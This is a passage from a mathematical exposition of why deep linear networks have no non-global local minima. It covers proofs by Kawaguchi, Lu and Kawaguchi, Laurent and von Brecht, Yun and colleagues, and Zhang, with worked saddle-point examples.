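At any local minimum, the gradient is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, so both conditions hold. Setting k = L makes P the identity and S the middle product W_{L−1} ... W_2. So either G = 0, which makes the point a global minimum, or T has the same rank as the middle product.

Suppose the middle product has rank p and the network has at most p outputs. If G is not zero, T has rank p. T has one row per output, so there must be exactly p outputs. The columns of T then span the whole output space, so Π is the identity and A = M. Since M is the best matrix of any rank, the point is a global minimum.

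Suppose instead that the middle product has rank p and the network has more than p outputs. If G is not zero, T again has rank p, and by the eigenvector condition its columns span the same space as the top p eigenvectors of Σ. Then A is M projected onto that space, which is the best product of rank p. This is the deep version of the global minimum that Baldi and Hornik found.

The argument so far uses only the gradient and the Hessian, so it also proves the fourth part of the theorem, that a critical point whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue is a global minimum when the middle product has rank p.

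The remaining possibility is that the middle product has rank below p. Let q be the smaller of p and the number of outputs. If T has rank q or more, its columns span the output space, because the rank of T cannot exceed that of the middle product. Then A = M as before. The case where T has rank below q is difficult because the Hessian may give no descent direction.

Kawaguchi's solution was to move to a nearby point with the same loss and a higher rank. If a point is a local minimum, any point close enough to it with the same loss is also a local minimum, so the rank conditions still hold after a small loss-preserving perturbation. The proof changes the matrices one at a time, starting from the input.

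T has rank below p and the first hidden layer has width at least p, so T has a nonzero kernel. Adding vectors from this kernel to the columns of W_1 leaves TW_1 unchanged and can raise the rank of W_1 to at least q.

Now suppose that W_{k−1} ... W_1 has rank at least q. Then S also has rank at least q. If T has the same rank as S, the earlier argument shows that the point is a global minimum. Otherwise PᵀG = 0. This equation has the same form as TᵀG = 0, so A is also the projection of M onto the span of the columns of P. By the condition on XYᵀ, the rank of M equals the number of outputs, so the projections for P and T must be the same. P therefore has the same low rank as T, and hence a nonzero kernel. Adding vectors from this kernel to the columns of W_k leaves the network's output unchanged. Because W_{k−1} ... W_1 has rank at least q, a suitable addition raises the rank of W_k ... W_1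 to at least q.

This continues until k = L, where P is the identity. Its kernel contains only zero, and PᵀG = 0 reduces to G = 0. Either G is zero or T has rank at least q, and in either case the new point is a global minimum. The original point has the same loss, so it is a global minimum too.

The running example shows what these changes do at a saddle. Take three 3 × 3 matrices, each equal to diag(c, 0, 0) with c = ∛3. The product is diag(3, 0, 0) and the loss is 2.5. The network has already matched the largest entry, so tilting does not help, and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. Now make these changes in turn:

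1. Replace the two zeros on the diagonal of W_1 with a small positive t. The loss stays at 2.5, because W_2 multiplies the new entries by zero.
2. Do the same in W_2. The loss still stays at 2.5, because W_3 multiplies the new entries by zero.
3. Do the same in W_3. The product becomes diag(3, t³, t³), and the loss falls to 2.5 − 3t³ + t⁶.

After the second change, the weights are no longer a critical point, because the gradient with respect to W_3 is diag(0, −2t², −t²). The first two changes don't lower the loss, but they allow the third to lower it. For t = 0.1, the total decrease is only about 0.003.

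### The ascent half

The argument so far rules out non-global local minima. A saddle also cannot be a local maximum, and Kawaguchi proved separately that the loss has no local maxima.

If T is not zero, changing W_1 is enough to increase the loss. Some V satisfies TV ≠ 0, and replacing W_1 by W_1 + tV increases the loss by exactly ½t²‖TVX‖², because the first-order change is zero at a critical point. This increase is positive for t ≠ 0 because XXᵀ is invertible.

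If T is zero, changing W_1 has no effect. Kawaguchi then used the rank condition that every local maximum must satisfy because its Hessian has no positive eigenvalue. Much as before, small changes to the matrices from W_2 onwards make T nonzero without changing the loss. The new point would still be a local maximum, but the loss increases along W_1 when T is nonzero, which is a contradiction. The scaling argument by Lejay and colleagues in the first section reaches the same conclusion with much less work. Sun and colleagues describe Kawaguchi's whole proof as rather complicated, and *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) gives a shorter one for local minima.

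### Why second derivatives are not enough

The three-weight loss in the first section has a saddle that cannot be identified from its Hessian. Kawaguchi gave an example for general deep networks by setting W_1, ..., W_{L−1} to zero and letting W_L be any matrix, and stated that the whole Hessian is zero there. This is correct for L ≥ 4, because at least three matrices are zero and the product changes only if all of them change. The statement fails for L = 3 if W_3 is not zero, because changing W_1 and W_2 together alters the product at second order, and the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. Setting W_3 to zero as well gives a non-strict saddle, so such saddles still exist for L = 3.

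Kawaguchi needed the loss-preserving changes because the gradient and Hessian are not enough to distinguish a non-strict saddle from a local minimum. The fourth part of the theorem shows that non-strict saddles can occur only where the middle product has rank below p. A later section gives the full classification.

The distinction also affects training speed. Kawaguchi suggested that networks with two matrices can be trained in polynomial time by methods that use second derivatives, or by gradient descent with suitable noise, because the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue before the weights reach the saddle. He left efficient methods for deeper networks as an open problem.

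### The extension to ReLU networks

Kawaguchi also answered part of the open problem from 2015. He kept only parts of two of the seven assumptions behind the spin-glass model, namely that each path through the ReLU network is active with the same probability ρ, independently of the inputs and the weights. The average output over these random activations is then ρ times the output of a linear network with the same weights. A scaling factor of 1/ρ cancels the ρ, so the loss of the average output equals the linear network's loss, and all four parts of the theorem carry over.

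This removes the random inputs, the repeated weights and the sphere, and it restores the targets to the loss. It also gives a stronger conclusion than the spin-glass model, that there are no poor local minima rather than few. But that conclusion depends mostly on the two remaining assumptions, which turn the nonlinear network into a linear one.

One difficulty is that the output is averaged over the random activations before the error is computed. Take a single weight w with input 1 and target 1, and suppose its path is active half the time. The scaled output is 2w or 0, with average w, so the loss of the average output is ½(w − 1)², which is smallest at w = 1. The average of the losses is w² − w + ½, which is smallest at w = ½. Training a network with random activations would normally minimise the average of the losses.

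The independence assumption is a more serious problem, because in a real ReLU network the weights determine which paths are active. Suppose a network has output v·max(0, w), input 1 and target 1. If w is negative, the output is 0 and the loss is ½, and small enough changes to v and w don't affect either, so every such point is a non-global local minimum. In Kawaguchi's averaged model, the path would be active with the same probability whatever the sign of w, so these minima disappear. Larger networks have such minima too. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) proved in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* that, for almost all practical datasets, ReLU networks with one hidden layer have infinitely many non-global local minima. The corollary therefore holds for an averaged linear model, but its conclusion is false for ordinary ReLU networks.

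Kawaguchi wrote that the theory "does not yet directly apply to the practical situation" and that future work should remove the two remaining assumptions. He concluded from the linear theorem that any poor local minima in a deep nonlinear network must come from the nonlinear units, since depth alone does not create them.

Sun and colleagues note that Kawaguchi's theorem holds at every width, so it cannot explain why, in practice, wide networks train well and narrow ones often do not.

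## 2017 and 2018: changing the weights without changing the loss

Kawaguchi's proof relies mainly on the Hessian and uses loss-preserving perturbations only where the Hessian is not enough. Over the next two years, several researchers found shorter proofs by making these perturbations the main tool. The new proofs need only first derivatives, and some also work for losses other than the squared loss.

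### A general lemma

The gradient is zero at a critical point, so it cannot reveal a direction of lower loss. It may be non-zero at a nearby point with the same loss, however, and a step from there can go below the starting value. Trager and colleagues turned this observation into a lemma that applies to nonlinear models as well as linear ones:

*Let θ be a critical point of F. Suppose that, arbitrarily close to θ, there are points with the same loss as θ and a non-zero gradient. Then θ is a saddle.*

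Their version requires the nearby weights to represent the same function as θ, which for a linear network usually means having the same product A, but the proof uses only the fact that the losses are equal.

To prove it, choose any distance r > 0. By assumption there is a point θ′ within r/2 of θ with F(θ′) = F(θ) and a non-zero gradient g. Because F is differentiable, a step of −sg from θ′ changes the loss by −s‖g‖², and a step of +sg changes it by +s‖g‖², each plus an error that shrinks faster than s. For small enough positive s, the loss is therefore below F(θ) at θ′ − sg and above F(θ) at θ′ + sg. If we keep the steps shorter than r/2, both points lie within r of θ. Since r was arbitrary, θ is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum.

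The proof never expands F around θ, so it works however flat the loss is there. It also rules out local minima and local maxima with a single argument, whereas Kawaguchi needed a separate one for the maxima.

The loss ½(abc − 1)² illustrates the lemma. Its gradient and Hessian are both zero at the origin. If a and c move to a small nonzero ε while b stays at 0, the product abc is still 0 and the loss is still ½, but the derivative with respect to b, (abc − 1)ac, becomes −ε². Raising b to a small positive t then lowers the loss to ½(1 − ε²t)², and lowering b to −t raises it to ½(1 + ε²t)². Since ε and t can be arbitrarily small, the origin is a saddle, as shown in the first section by moving all three weights at once.

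Moving only one weight would have left the gradient at zero, because each partial derivative contains the product of the other two weights, and at (ε, 0, 0) at least one of those two is zero. With L weights, we have to move L − 1 of them before a derivative becomes non-zero, and its size is then ε to the power L − 1, which shrinks as the network gets deeper.

The lemma gives a sufficient condition for a saddle, not a necessary one. For example, x³ has a saddle at 0, since it is positive on one side and negative on the other. The lemma doesn't apply there because x³ equals 0 at no other point.

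For a linear network, the lemma reduces the problem to algebra. Let S_k = W_k ... W_1 be the product of the first k matrices, and let P_k = W_L ... W_{k+1} be the product of the matrices after W_k. Let S_0 and P_L be identity matrices. The gradient of F with respect to W_k is then

P_kᵀ G S_{k−1}ᵀ.

A perturbation that leaves A unchanged also leaves G unchanged, because G depends only on A. It can change only the two matrices on either side of G. At a critical point with G ≠ 0, the product of G and these matrices is zero for every k, and the task is to find a small perturbation that keeps A fixed but makes the product nonzero for at least one k.

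### Restoring the rank

Lu and Kawaguchi's 2017 paper *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* uses loss-preserving perturbations to compare the deep network with the simpler problem of minimising f(R) over all matrices R of rank at most r, where r is the smallest width in the network, counting the input and output. These matrices are exactly the products that the network can represent. For the squared loss, every local minimum of the simpler problem is global if the rows of X are linearly independent. Lu and Kawaguchi prove this by rotating a chosen singular direction towards an omitted one with a larger singular value, much as Baldi and Hornik did, but without assuming that the singular values are distinct.

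It remains to show that a local minimum of the deep network corresponds to a local minimum of the simpler problem. Baldi's informal argument failed at this step because small changes to the weights cannot always produce every small change to the product. Lu and Kawaguchi therefore start from a local minimum of the deep network and move, without changing the loss, to a nearby point where the product has rank r. There, small changes to the weights can produce any small change to the product that keeps its rank at most r.

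If every matrix except W_i is held fixed, the loss is a convex quadratic function of W_i, so every matrix on the straight line through two minimisers is also a minimiser. At a local minimum of the network's loss, W_i is one of these minimisers. Suppose another minimiser, Ŵ_i, has full rank, meaning the highest rank its shape allows. Moving W_i a small fraction μ of the way towards Ŵ_i then leaves the loss unchanged. At least one of the largest square submatrices of Ŵ_i has a non-zero determinant. Along the line, the determinant of that submatrix is a polynomial in μ that is non-zero at μ = 1, so it vanishes for only finitely many values of μ. An arbitrarily small move can therefore give W_i full rank. If the move is small enough, the new point is also a local minimum, because it has the same loss as the original and lies close to it.

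This procedure eventually fails at a saddle. In the previous section's example, where all three matrices equal diag(∛3, 0, 0), the diagonal zeros of the first two can be changed to a small nonzero t without changing the loss. With those two matrices fixed, the only minimiser for W_3 is diag(∛3, 2/t², 1/t²), which is far from the current W_3. The new point is therefore not a local minimum. The original isn't one either, because the new point has the same loss and can be made arbitrarily close to it.

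The paper assumes that X and Y each have linearly independent rows, which is not quite enough for the one-matrix step. For example, with one input, one output and two training examples, X = (1, 0) and Y = (0, 1), the loss of a network with two weights is ½ + ½(w_2w_1)². The point w_1 = 0, w_2 = 1 is a global minimum, but w_1 does not have full rank as a 1 × 1 matrix, and any small non-zero value of w_1 raises the loss. The theorem that the step supports is still true, and *Depth creates no more spurious local minima* proves it without any conditions on the data.

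The product of full-rank matrices may not have full rank. For example, the row (1, 0) and the column (0, 1)ᵀ both have full rank, but their product is 0. Lu and Kawaguchi deal with this by merging neighbouring matrices. Let B be the matrix whose output is the narrowest layer, and let C be the matrix just before it. B has r linearly independent rows, so BBᵀ is invertible. For any small matrix D, adding Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹D to C changes BC by D. BC can therefore be adjusted as freely as a single matrix, and the one-matrix step can raise its rank to r. Repeating this towards the input, and then towards the output from the other side of the narrowest layer, gives two products of rank r that meet in a layer of width r, so the full product has rank r.

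### From small changes of the product to small changes of the weights

Suppose now that the product A = W_2W_1 has rank r and that the layer between the two matrices has width r. Let R be any matrix close to A with rank at most r. Since a small change cannot lower the rank of A, the rank of R is exactly r. Define

W_2′ = R W_1ᵀ(W_1W_1ᵀ)⁻¹.

The formula gives W_2 when R = A, so W_2′ is close to W_2 when R is close to A. The columns of W_2′ lie in the span of the columns of R, and both matrices have rank r, so the two spans are the same. There is therefore a matrix W_1′ with W_2′W_1′ = R. It is unique because the columns of W_2′ are linearly independent, and it is close to W_1. So every small change to A that respects the rank limit can be produced by small changes to W_1 and W_2. Lu and Kawaguchi prove the same result using the fact that a small change to a full-rank matrix changes its singular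 vectors and singular values only slightly. They extend the result to any number of matrices by splitting off one at a time.

If R is close to A and has rank at most r, then R is the product of some weights close to the local minimum. The loss at those weights is at least the loss at the local minimum, so f(R) ≥ f(A). Hence A is a local minimum of the simpler problem and therefore a global one.

Levin, Kileel and Boumal (2022) generalized this step in *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes*. They call a smooth map from weights to outputs open at a point if small changes to the weights around that point produce every sufficiently small change in the output within the set of reachable outputs. They proved that the map is open at a point exactly when, for every continuous loss, a local minimum at those weights gives a local minimum at the corresponding output.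 If the map is not open there, some smooth loss has a local minimum at those weights but not at the corresponding output.

Matrix multiplication is not open everywhere, as the pair diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) from the discussion of Baldi's argument shows, so an argument that compares the two problems for all losses fails at some weights. A proof for all weights must either move to weights where multiplication is open, as Lu and Kawaguchi do, or use a property of the loss.

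### The proof by Laurent and von Brecht

Laurent and von Brecht (2018), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, avoided the comparison between the two problems and proved directly that G is zero at every local minimum. Their theorem has two conditions:

- The function f is differentiable. It does not have to be convex.
- The network has no bottleneck. If d_0 is the width of the input, d_L the width of the output and d_k the width of hidden layer k, every d_k is at least as large as the smaller of d_0 and d_L.

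The argument requires no conditions on the training data. If f is also convex, G = 0 means that A minimises f over all matrices, so the local minimum is global. This covers the squared loss as well as the logistic and cross-entropy losses, the standard losses for classification. A classifier satisfies the width condition if each hidden layer has at least as many units as there are classes.

The proof assumes that the output is at least as wide as the input, so d_k ≥ d_0 for every k. If the output is narrower, we can transpose the problem. The transpose of A is W_1ᵀ ... W_Lᵀ, which is the product for a network with the input and output swapped. The function g(A) = f(Aᵀ) is differentiable whenever f is.

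At a local minimum the gradient with respect to the last matrix is zero, so GS_{L−1}ᵀ = 0, or equivalently S_{L−1}Gᵀ = 0. In the easy case, the kernel of S_{L−1} contains only the zero vector, so every column of Gᵀ must be zero and the proof is finished.

Otherwise S_{L−1} sends some non-zero vector to zero. If S_k sends a vector to zero, so does S_{k+1} = W_{k+1}S_k, so the kernels can only grow as k increases. We write m for the first index k at which the kernel of S_k contains a non-zero vector. The kernel of S_{m−1} then contains only zero, while the kernels of S_m, ..., S_{L−1} all contain non-zero vectors.

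**Changes that leave A fixed.** For k from m to L − 1, the matrix S_k has d_0 columns and rank below d_0. It has at least d_0 rows, so its rows are linearly dependent, and some vector u_k of length 1 satisfies u_kᵀS_k = 0. In other words, no input to the network produces any activity along the direction u_k in hidden layer k. It makes no difference how the next matrix treats that direction, so we can replace W_{k+1} with

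W̃_{k+1} = W_{k+1} + δ_{k+1} w_{k+1} u_kᵀ,

where δ_{k+1} is a small non-negative number and w_{k+1} is any vector of length 1. The added matrix has rank one and responds only to activity along u_k.

Suppose we make this change in every matrix from W_{m+1} to W_L. The partial product S_m stays the same because the first m matrices have not changed. Since u_mᵀS_m = 0, we have W̃_{m+1}S_m = W_{m+1}S_m, so S_{m+1} does not change either. The same argument applies to every later partial product, including A itself, so the loss and G stay the same.

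**All the new points are critical.** The original point is a local minimum, so by the reasoning used for the lemma, the new point is a local minimum too when the δs are small enough. Its gradient with respect to W_m must be zero. Written in transposed form, this says

S_{m−1} Gᵀ W̃_L ... W̃_{m+1} = 0.

The kernel of S_{m−1} contains only zero, so we can drop that factor:

Gᵀ W̃_L ... W̃_{m+1} = 0.

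This equation holds for every choice of the unit vectors w and of small enough δs.

**Removing one matrix at a time.** Compare the equation for a positive δ_{m+1} with the equation for δ_{m+1} = 0, keeping all the other choices the same. Subtracting one from the other and dividing by δ_{m+1} leaves

Gᵀ W̃_L ... W̃_{m+2} w_{m+1} u_mᵀ = 0.

Multiply on the right by u_m. Since u_mᵀu_m = 1, the result is Gᵀ W̃_L ... W̃_{m+2} w_{m+1} = 0. The vector w_{m+1} can point in any direction, so the matrix in front of it must be zero:

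Gᵀ W̃_L ... W̃_{m+2} = 0.

This is the same equation with one matrix fewer. Repeating the step removes the remaining matrices, and the last repetition gives Gᵀ = 0. ∎

By this argument, if all these small loss-preserving changes lead to critical points, then G = 0. So from any critical point with G ≠ 0, some arbitrarily small change leads to a point with the same loss and a non-zero gradient, and the original point is a saddle by the general lemma. This result is stronger than the theorem about local minima that Laurent and von Brecht used the construction to prove.

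### The same product, two different saddles

Two critical points of the running example show how the index m affects the proof. Both have three 3 × 3 matrices with product diag(3, 0, 0), so both have G = diag(0, −2, −1) and loss 2.5.

The first point is the familiar one where all three matrices equal diag(∛3, 0, 0). The first matrix, W_1, already has a kernel, so m = 1 and both later matrices have to change. Setting the second diagonal entry of each to a small δ makes the gradient with respect to W_1 equal to diag(0, −2δ², 0). Raising the second diagonal entry of W_1 to t then lowers the loss by 2δ²t − ½δ⁴t², which is about 0.002 for δ = t = 0.1.

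At the second point, W_1 is the identity, W_2 = diag(3, 0, 0) and W_3 = diag(1, 0, 0). All three gradients are again zero. The identity has no kernel, so m = 2 and only W_3 has to change. Setting its second diagonal entry to δ makes the gradient with respect to W_2 equal to diag(0, −2δ, 0). Raising the second diagonal entry of W_2 to t then lowers the loss by 2δt − ½δ²t², which is about 0.02 for the same values. Here the loss falls at second order, so the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. So two points with the same product and loss can differ in how steeply the loss falls away from them.

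The running example also shows where the proof uses the width condition. Suppose the network has two matrices and a single hidden unit, and is at the saddle with product diag(0, 2, 0) and W_1 = (0, √2, 0). W_1 has a non-trivial kernel, but its only row is non-zero, so no non-zero u satisfies uᵀW_1 = 0, and the hidden layer has no inactive direction for the construction to use. The conclusion G = 0 is also impossible here, because G = A − Y, and A has rank at most 1 while Y has rank 3. As Laurent and von Brecht point out, the theorem always fails in a network with a bottleneck if the function's gradient vanishes only at full-rank matrices. But the theorem of Baldi and Hornik still holds for such a network, so a bottleneck does not by itself create non-global local minima.

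### A test for saddles

In their 2018 paper on nonlinear networks, Yun and colleagues independently proved the stronger statement that, for a linear network with no bottleneck and a differentiable f, every critical point with G ≠ 0 is a saddle. They construct a perturbation from the singular vectors of G, rather than arguing that a suitable one must exist, and also construct nearby points of lower and higher loss.

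The simplest case again has an output at least as wide as the input. Let σ be the largest singular value of G, with unit singular vectors p and q, so that pᵀG = σqᵀ. Suppose the last hidden layer has a direction v that no input activates, but that some change in the first hidden layer could activate. That means vᵀS_{L−1} = 0, while vᵀW_{L−1} ... W_2 is not zero. Adding εpvᵀ to W_L leaves A unchanged. The gradient with respect to W_1 was zero before and is now

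εσ (W_{L−1} ... W_2)ᵀ v qᵀ,

which is not zero. Moving W_1 a short way against this gradient lowers the loss, and moving it the other way raises the loss. When there is no such v, they also add small rank-one matrices to W_1, W_2 and as many later matrices as necessary, linking q to a direction that the remaining matrices can use.

These results imply that, if f is convex, a critical point is a global minimum when G = 0 and a saddle otherwise, so we need to compute only one matrix to classify it. Computing G can also show that a large reduction in the loss is still possible when the training gradient is small. In the three-weight example with a = b = c = 0.1, G = abc − 1 is about −1, but each partial derivative is only about −0.01 because G is multiplied by small weights.

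For the squared loss, the rank of A can sometimes show whether a critical point is a global minimum or a saddle. If A has full rank at a critical point, one of the gradient equations forces G to be zero. For example, when the output is at least as wide as the input, S_{L−1} then has a trivial kernel, and the easy case of the proof applies. The survey by Wendin and Altafini states that, for a target of full rank, a critical point is a global minimum if its product has the same rank as the target and a saddle if its product has lower rank.

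### Ascent under the squared loss

The lemma gives both an ascent and a descent direction, but only at points where a suitable perturbation exists. In the example with one hidden unit and product diag(0, 2, 0), every way of writing that product as a column times a row is a critical point, so no change that preserves the product leads to a non-zero gradient. For the squared loss, the earlier sections ruled out local maxima by changing W_1 or by scaling all the matrices together, but scaling W_1 alone is enough. At a critical point, multiplying W_1 by 1 + t raises the loss by ½t²‖AX‖², which is positive for t ≠ 0 if A is not zero and the rows of X are linearly independent. In the example with one hidden unit, the increase is 2t².

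If A = 0, scaling has no effect. The lemma covers this case in a network without a bottleneck, because a critical point with A = 0 and G ≠ 0 is a saddle and so has an ascent direction. If G = 0, the point is a global minimum. With a bottleneck, we can use the argument from the first section, which reverses the sign of one small added matrix.

Other proofs from this period divide the problem in a similar way. *Global optimality conditions for deep neural networks* (2017) covers networks with more outputs than inputs. If the product of all matrices except the last is not zero, it shows that the loss has positive curvature in the last matrix. If that product is zero, it constructs two nearby points and shows that at least one has a higher loss. *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks* (2018) shows that the Hessian has a positive eigenvalue unless the product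 is zero. In that case, it shifts the weights slightly and finds positive curvature at the shifted point.

### A loss with a kink

Laurent and von Brecht also showed that their theorem fails if f is convex but not differentiable. Their example has one input, one hidden unit and two outputs, so it has no bottleneck. W_1 is a single number w, W_2 is a column (p, q)ᵀ, and the product is the pair (x, y) = (wp, wq). The loss is

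f(x, y) = |x| + max(1 − y, 0) − 1.

This function is convex and its slope is bounded, but it has a kink along the line x = 0. Its minimum value is −1, which occurs when x = 0 and y ≥ 1. The network can reach this value with w = 1 and W_2 = (0, 1)ᵀ.

Now consider w = 0 and W_2 = (1, 0)ᵀ. The product is (0, 0) and the loss is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Change each of the three numbers by at most ¼, so that |w| ≤ ¼, p ≥ ¾ and |q| ≤ ¼. Then wq is at most 1/16, which is below 1, so the second term of f is 1 − wq. The loss is therefore

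|w|p − wq ≥ |w|(p − |q|) ≥ ½|w| ≥ 0.

No nearby point has a loss below 0, so this is a local minimum, although the global minimum is −1.

The function f decreases from (0, 0) if y increases while x stays at 0. Small changes to the weights cannot produce that move, because W_2, and therefore any non-zero product, points almost along the x-axis. Any small step that increases y moves x several times as far, which raises f overall. The map from the weights to the product is not open at this point.

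The lemma fails here because of the kink in |x|. Tilting W_2 to (1, ε)ᵀ while w stays at 0 does not change the loss. If f were differentiable, the derivative with respect to w would now be non-zero. Instead, the kink outweighs the slope in y, so the loss rises at a rate of 1 − ε when w increases and 1 + ε when w decreases.

Smoothing the kink makes the theorem apply again, but the practical difference may be small. *Depth creates no more spurious local minima* notes that smooth functions can approximate convex losses that are not differentiable, such as the hinge loss used in classification. In the example above, we can replace |x| with √(x² + κ²) − κ, which is smooth and close to |x| when κ is small. The point w = 0, W_2 = (1, 0)ᵀ is then a saddle. If κ = 0.01, the negative eigenvalue of the Hessian there is only about −0.01, while the largest eigenvalue is about 100. Tilting W_2 to (1,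 0.1)ᵀ and then choosing the best w lowers the loss by only about 0.00005. The loss does not fall substantially until q is about as large as p, which requires turning W_2 by roughly 45 degrees.

If f is differentiable but not convex, the theorem guarantees only that a local minimum of F gives a critical point of f. For example, take the same weights and let f(x, y) = x² − y². The loss is w²(p² − q²), which is zero at w = 0, W_2 = (1, 0)ᵀ and never negative nearby, so this point is a local minimum of F. G is zero there, as the theorem requires, but (0, 0) is a saddle of f, and f falls without limit as y grows.

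Yun and colleagues give a condition that rules out this mismatch. If for some k the rows of P_k are linearly independent and so are the columns of S_{k−1}, then changing W_k alone can produce any small change in A. A critical point of F is then a minimum, maximum or saddle exactly when A is the same kind of point for f. The condition fails in the example because W_2 has two rows but only one column, and W_1 is zero.

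## 2017 to 2020: networks with a narrow middle layer

Laurent and von Brecht's theorem does not cover networks with a bottleneck, but many models need one, including autoencoders and low-rank approximation, which writes a large matrix as a product of two thin ones. If the narrowest hidden layer is a bottleneck of width r, the network can represent every matrix of rank at most r and no others. In the running example, a network with one hidden unit can represent only the rank-1 matrices and the zero matrix. These matrices form a curved set of dimension 5 inside the 9-dimensional space of 3 × 3 matrices.

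Without a bottleneck and with a convex f, a critical point is a global minimum if G = 0 and a saddle otherwise. This test fails when there is a bottleneck. In the running example, the best rank-1 product is diag(3, 0, 0), where G is diag(0, −2, −1). Increasing only the second diagonal entry would lower the loss, but it would also raise the rank to 2. So when G is not zero, a proof has to determine whether a small change to the weights can lower the loss or the rank limit prevents it.

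### A test for global minima

*Global optimality conditions for deep neural networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2017) shows how to tell the two kinds of critical point apart for the squared loss. It assumes that XXᵀ is invertible, YXᵀ has full rank and the positive eigenvalues of Σ are distinct. As before, M is the least-squares solution, and u_1, u_2, ... are the eigenvectors of Σ in order of decreasing eigenvalue.

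- If the network has no bottleneck, a critical point is a global minimum exactly when the product A has the highest rank its shape allows.
- If the narrowest layer is hidden layer j, with width r, a critical point is a global minimum exactly when A has rank r and the columns of W_L ... W_{j+1} span the same space as u_1, ..., u_r.

Every critical point that fails the test is a saddle.

The condition for a bottleneck comes from splitting the network at layer j. Let B_2 = W_L ... W_{j+1} and B_1 = W_j ... W_1, so that A = B_2B_1. Suppose A has rank r, where r is the width of layer j. For every i up to j, the column space of W_L ... W_{i+1} lies in that of B_2, which has dimension r. It also has dimension at least r, because A has rank r, so the two spaces are equal. The gradient equations for W_1, ..., W_j therefore together reduce to B_2ᵀG = 0. By the same argument on the other side, the remaining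 equations reduce to GB_1ᵀ = 0.

These are the critical-point equations of a network with only two matrices, B_2 and B_1, so the 1989 formula applies, and A is M projected onto the column space of B_2. A is the best product of rank r exactly when that column space is the span of u_1, ..., u_r.

In the running example with one hidden unit, the critical point with product diag(0, 2, 0) has the required rank of 1. However, B_2 is a multiple of u_2 instead of u_1, so the point is a saddle.

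The new test decides whether a critical point is a global minimum or a saddle using only a rank and a few eigenvectors. Kawaguchi's theorem provides no simple way to do this, and no efficient method is known for non-convex functions in general. The paper suggests applying the test during training. But training only comes near critical points, and tiny changes can alter the rank. Near the saddle with product diag(3, 0, 0) in a wide network, the actual product might be diag(3, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶), which has full rank. A practical version of the test would therefore need a tolerance for small singular values.

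The rank condition also applies to linear residual networks, in which each matrix has the form I + R_i. If all the singular values of every R_i are below 1, each factor is invertible and so is the product. Every critical point in this region is therefore a global minimum. Hardt and Ma had proved this for data generated by a matrix with positive determinant plus noise, and the 2017 paper removes the condition on the determinant. This adds little, because every I + R_i in the region has a positive determinant, and the region therefore contains no critical points when the true matrix has a negative determinant.

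Kawaguchi had also assumed that the network has no more outputs than inputs. Lu and Kawaguchi dropped this assumption when they proved that local minima are global, but they did not show that the other critical points are saddles. *Global optimality conditions for deep neural networks* shows this by proving, as outlined in the previous section, that the loss has no local maxima when the outputs outnumber the inputs. In the hard case, the proof adds small random changes to the matrices one at a time, starting from the input side, until the full product becomes nonzero. This gives one of the two nearby points, and reversing the sign of the last change gives the other.

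### Reducing a deep network to two matrices

Li Zhang's *Depth creates no more spurious local minima* covers networks with bottlenecks for any convex, differentiable f. Here r is now the smallest width in the network, counting the input and the output. The paper proves that the deep network has a non-global local minimum if and only if the two-matrix network with hidden width r has one for the same f. Since f includes both the data and the loss, the equivalence holds separately for each training problem.

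If the network has no bottleneck, Laurent and von Brecht's theorem shows that neither network has non-global local minima. Otherwise the narrowest layer is some hidden layer j, and we can again write A = B_2B_1. The main step is to prove the following lemma.

*At a local minimum of the deep network, either G = 0 or B_2 and B_1 both have rank r.*

We first show that a local minimum of the deep network satisfies the critical-point equations of the two-matrix network. If we hold W_1, ..., W_j fixed, the loss is a function of B_2 alone, f(B_2B_1). The remaining matrices form a network with r inputs and no bottleneck, and they are at a local minimum of this function. By Laurent and von Brecht's theorem, the gradient of the loss with respect to B_2 is therefore zero, so GB_1ᵀ = 0. The same argument with the other half of the network fixed gives B_2ᵀG = 0.

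Now suppose that G is not zero and B_2 has rank below r. For every i from 1 to j, the product W_L ... W_{i+1} also has rank below r, but it has at least r columns. It therefore sends some nonzero vector w_i to zero. Because the later matrices ignore activity along w_i, we can replace W_i with

W̃_i = W_i + w_i v_iᵀ

for any small vector v_i, and we can do this for all the matrices up to W_j at once without changing A. Laurent and von Brecht's perturbation used hidden directions that no input activates. This one uses hidden directions that have no effect on the output.

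The new weights have the same loss as the old ones. If the v_i are small enough, the new point is also a local minimum, and it has the same G. So GB̃_1ᵀ = 0 must hold, where B̃_1 = W̃_j ... W̃_1, which means that G must send every row of B̃_1 to zero. We can violate this requirement by choosing the v_i one at a time.

1. Start with the identity matrix, the product of no matrices. Because G is not zero, it does not send every row of the identity to zero. Let s be a row that it does not send to zero, and call such a row "live".
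2. Multiply by the next matrix W_i. If the result still has a live row, leave W_i unchanged.
3. If it has no live row, choose v_i to be δ times the unit vector that picks out the row s, where δ is small and positive. This adds a multiple of s to each row of the product, and at least one multiple is nonzero because w_i is nonzero. G sends the old row to zero but not the added multiple of s, so the new row is live.
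4. Repeat the last two steps up to W_j.

The final product B̃_1 then has a row b with Gbᵀ ≠ 0, which contradicts GB̃_1ᵀ = 0. So B_2 must have rank r. The same argument applied to the transposed network shows that B_1 also has rank r.

The theorem follows quickly. If G = 0, the point is a global minimum because f is convex. If not, B_2 has rank r, so the columns of W_{L−1} ... W_{j+1} are linearly independent. For any small matrix D, a small change to W_L alone can then change B_2 by exactly D. Similarly, a small change to W_1 can produce any small change to B_1. Therefore (B_2, B_1) is a local minimum of the two-matrix network, and if that network has only global minima, the deep network's local minimum is global too. For the converse, we can split any non-global local minimum of the two-matrix network into L factors. Small changes to the factors make only small changes to B_2 and B_1, so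 the factors form a non-global local minimum of the deep network. ∎

In an informal argument, Baldi assumed that every local minimum of the deep network carries over to the pair B_2 and B_1. The lemma supplies the missing step by showing that a local minimum can fail to carry over only where G is already zero.

For example, suppose the running example has three matrices, with hidden layers of width 3 and 2, and the only nonzero entry of each matrix is ∛3 in the top left corner. Then B_2 = W_3 has rank 1, below the bottleneck width of 2, so the point is not a local minimum. Setting the second diagonal entries of W_1 and W_2 to δ leaves the loss at 2.5, but the gradient with respect to W_3 gains an entry of −2δ². The descent direction uses the second bottleneck unit, which was previously unused. If the bottleneck had width 1, it would have no unused unit, and the same product would be the global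 minimum.

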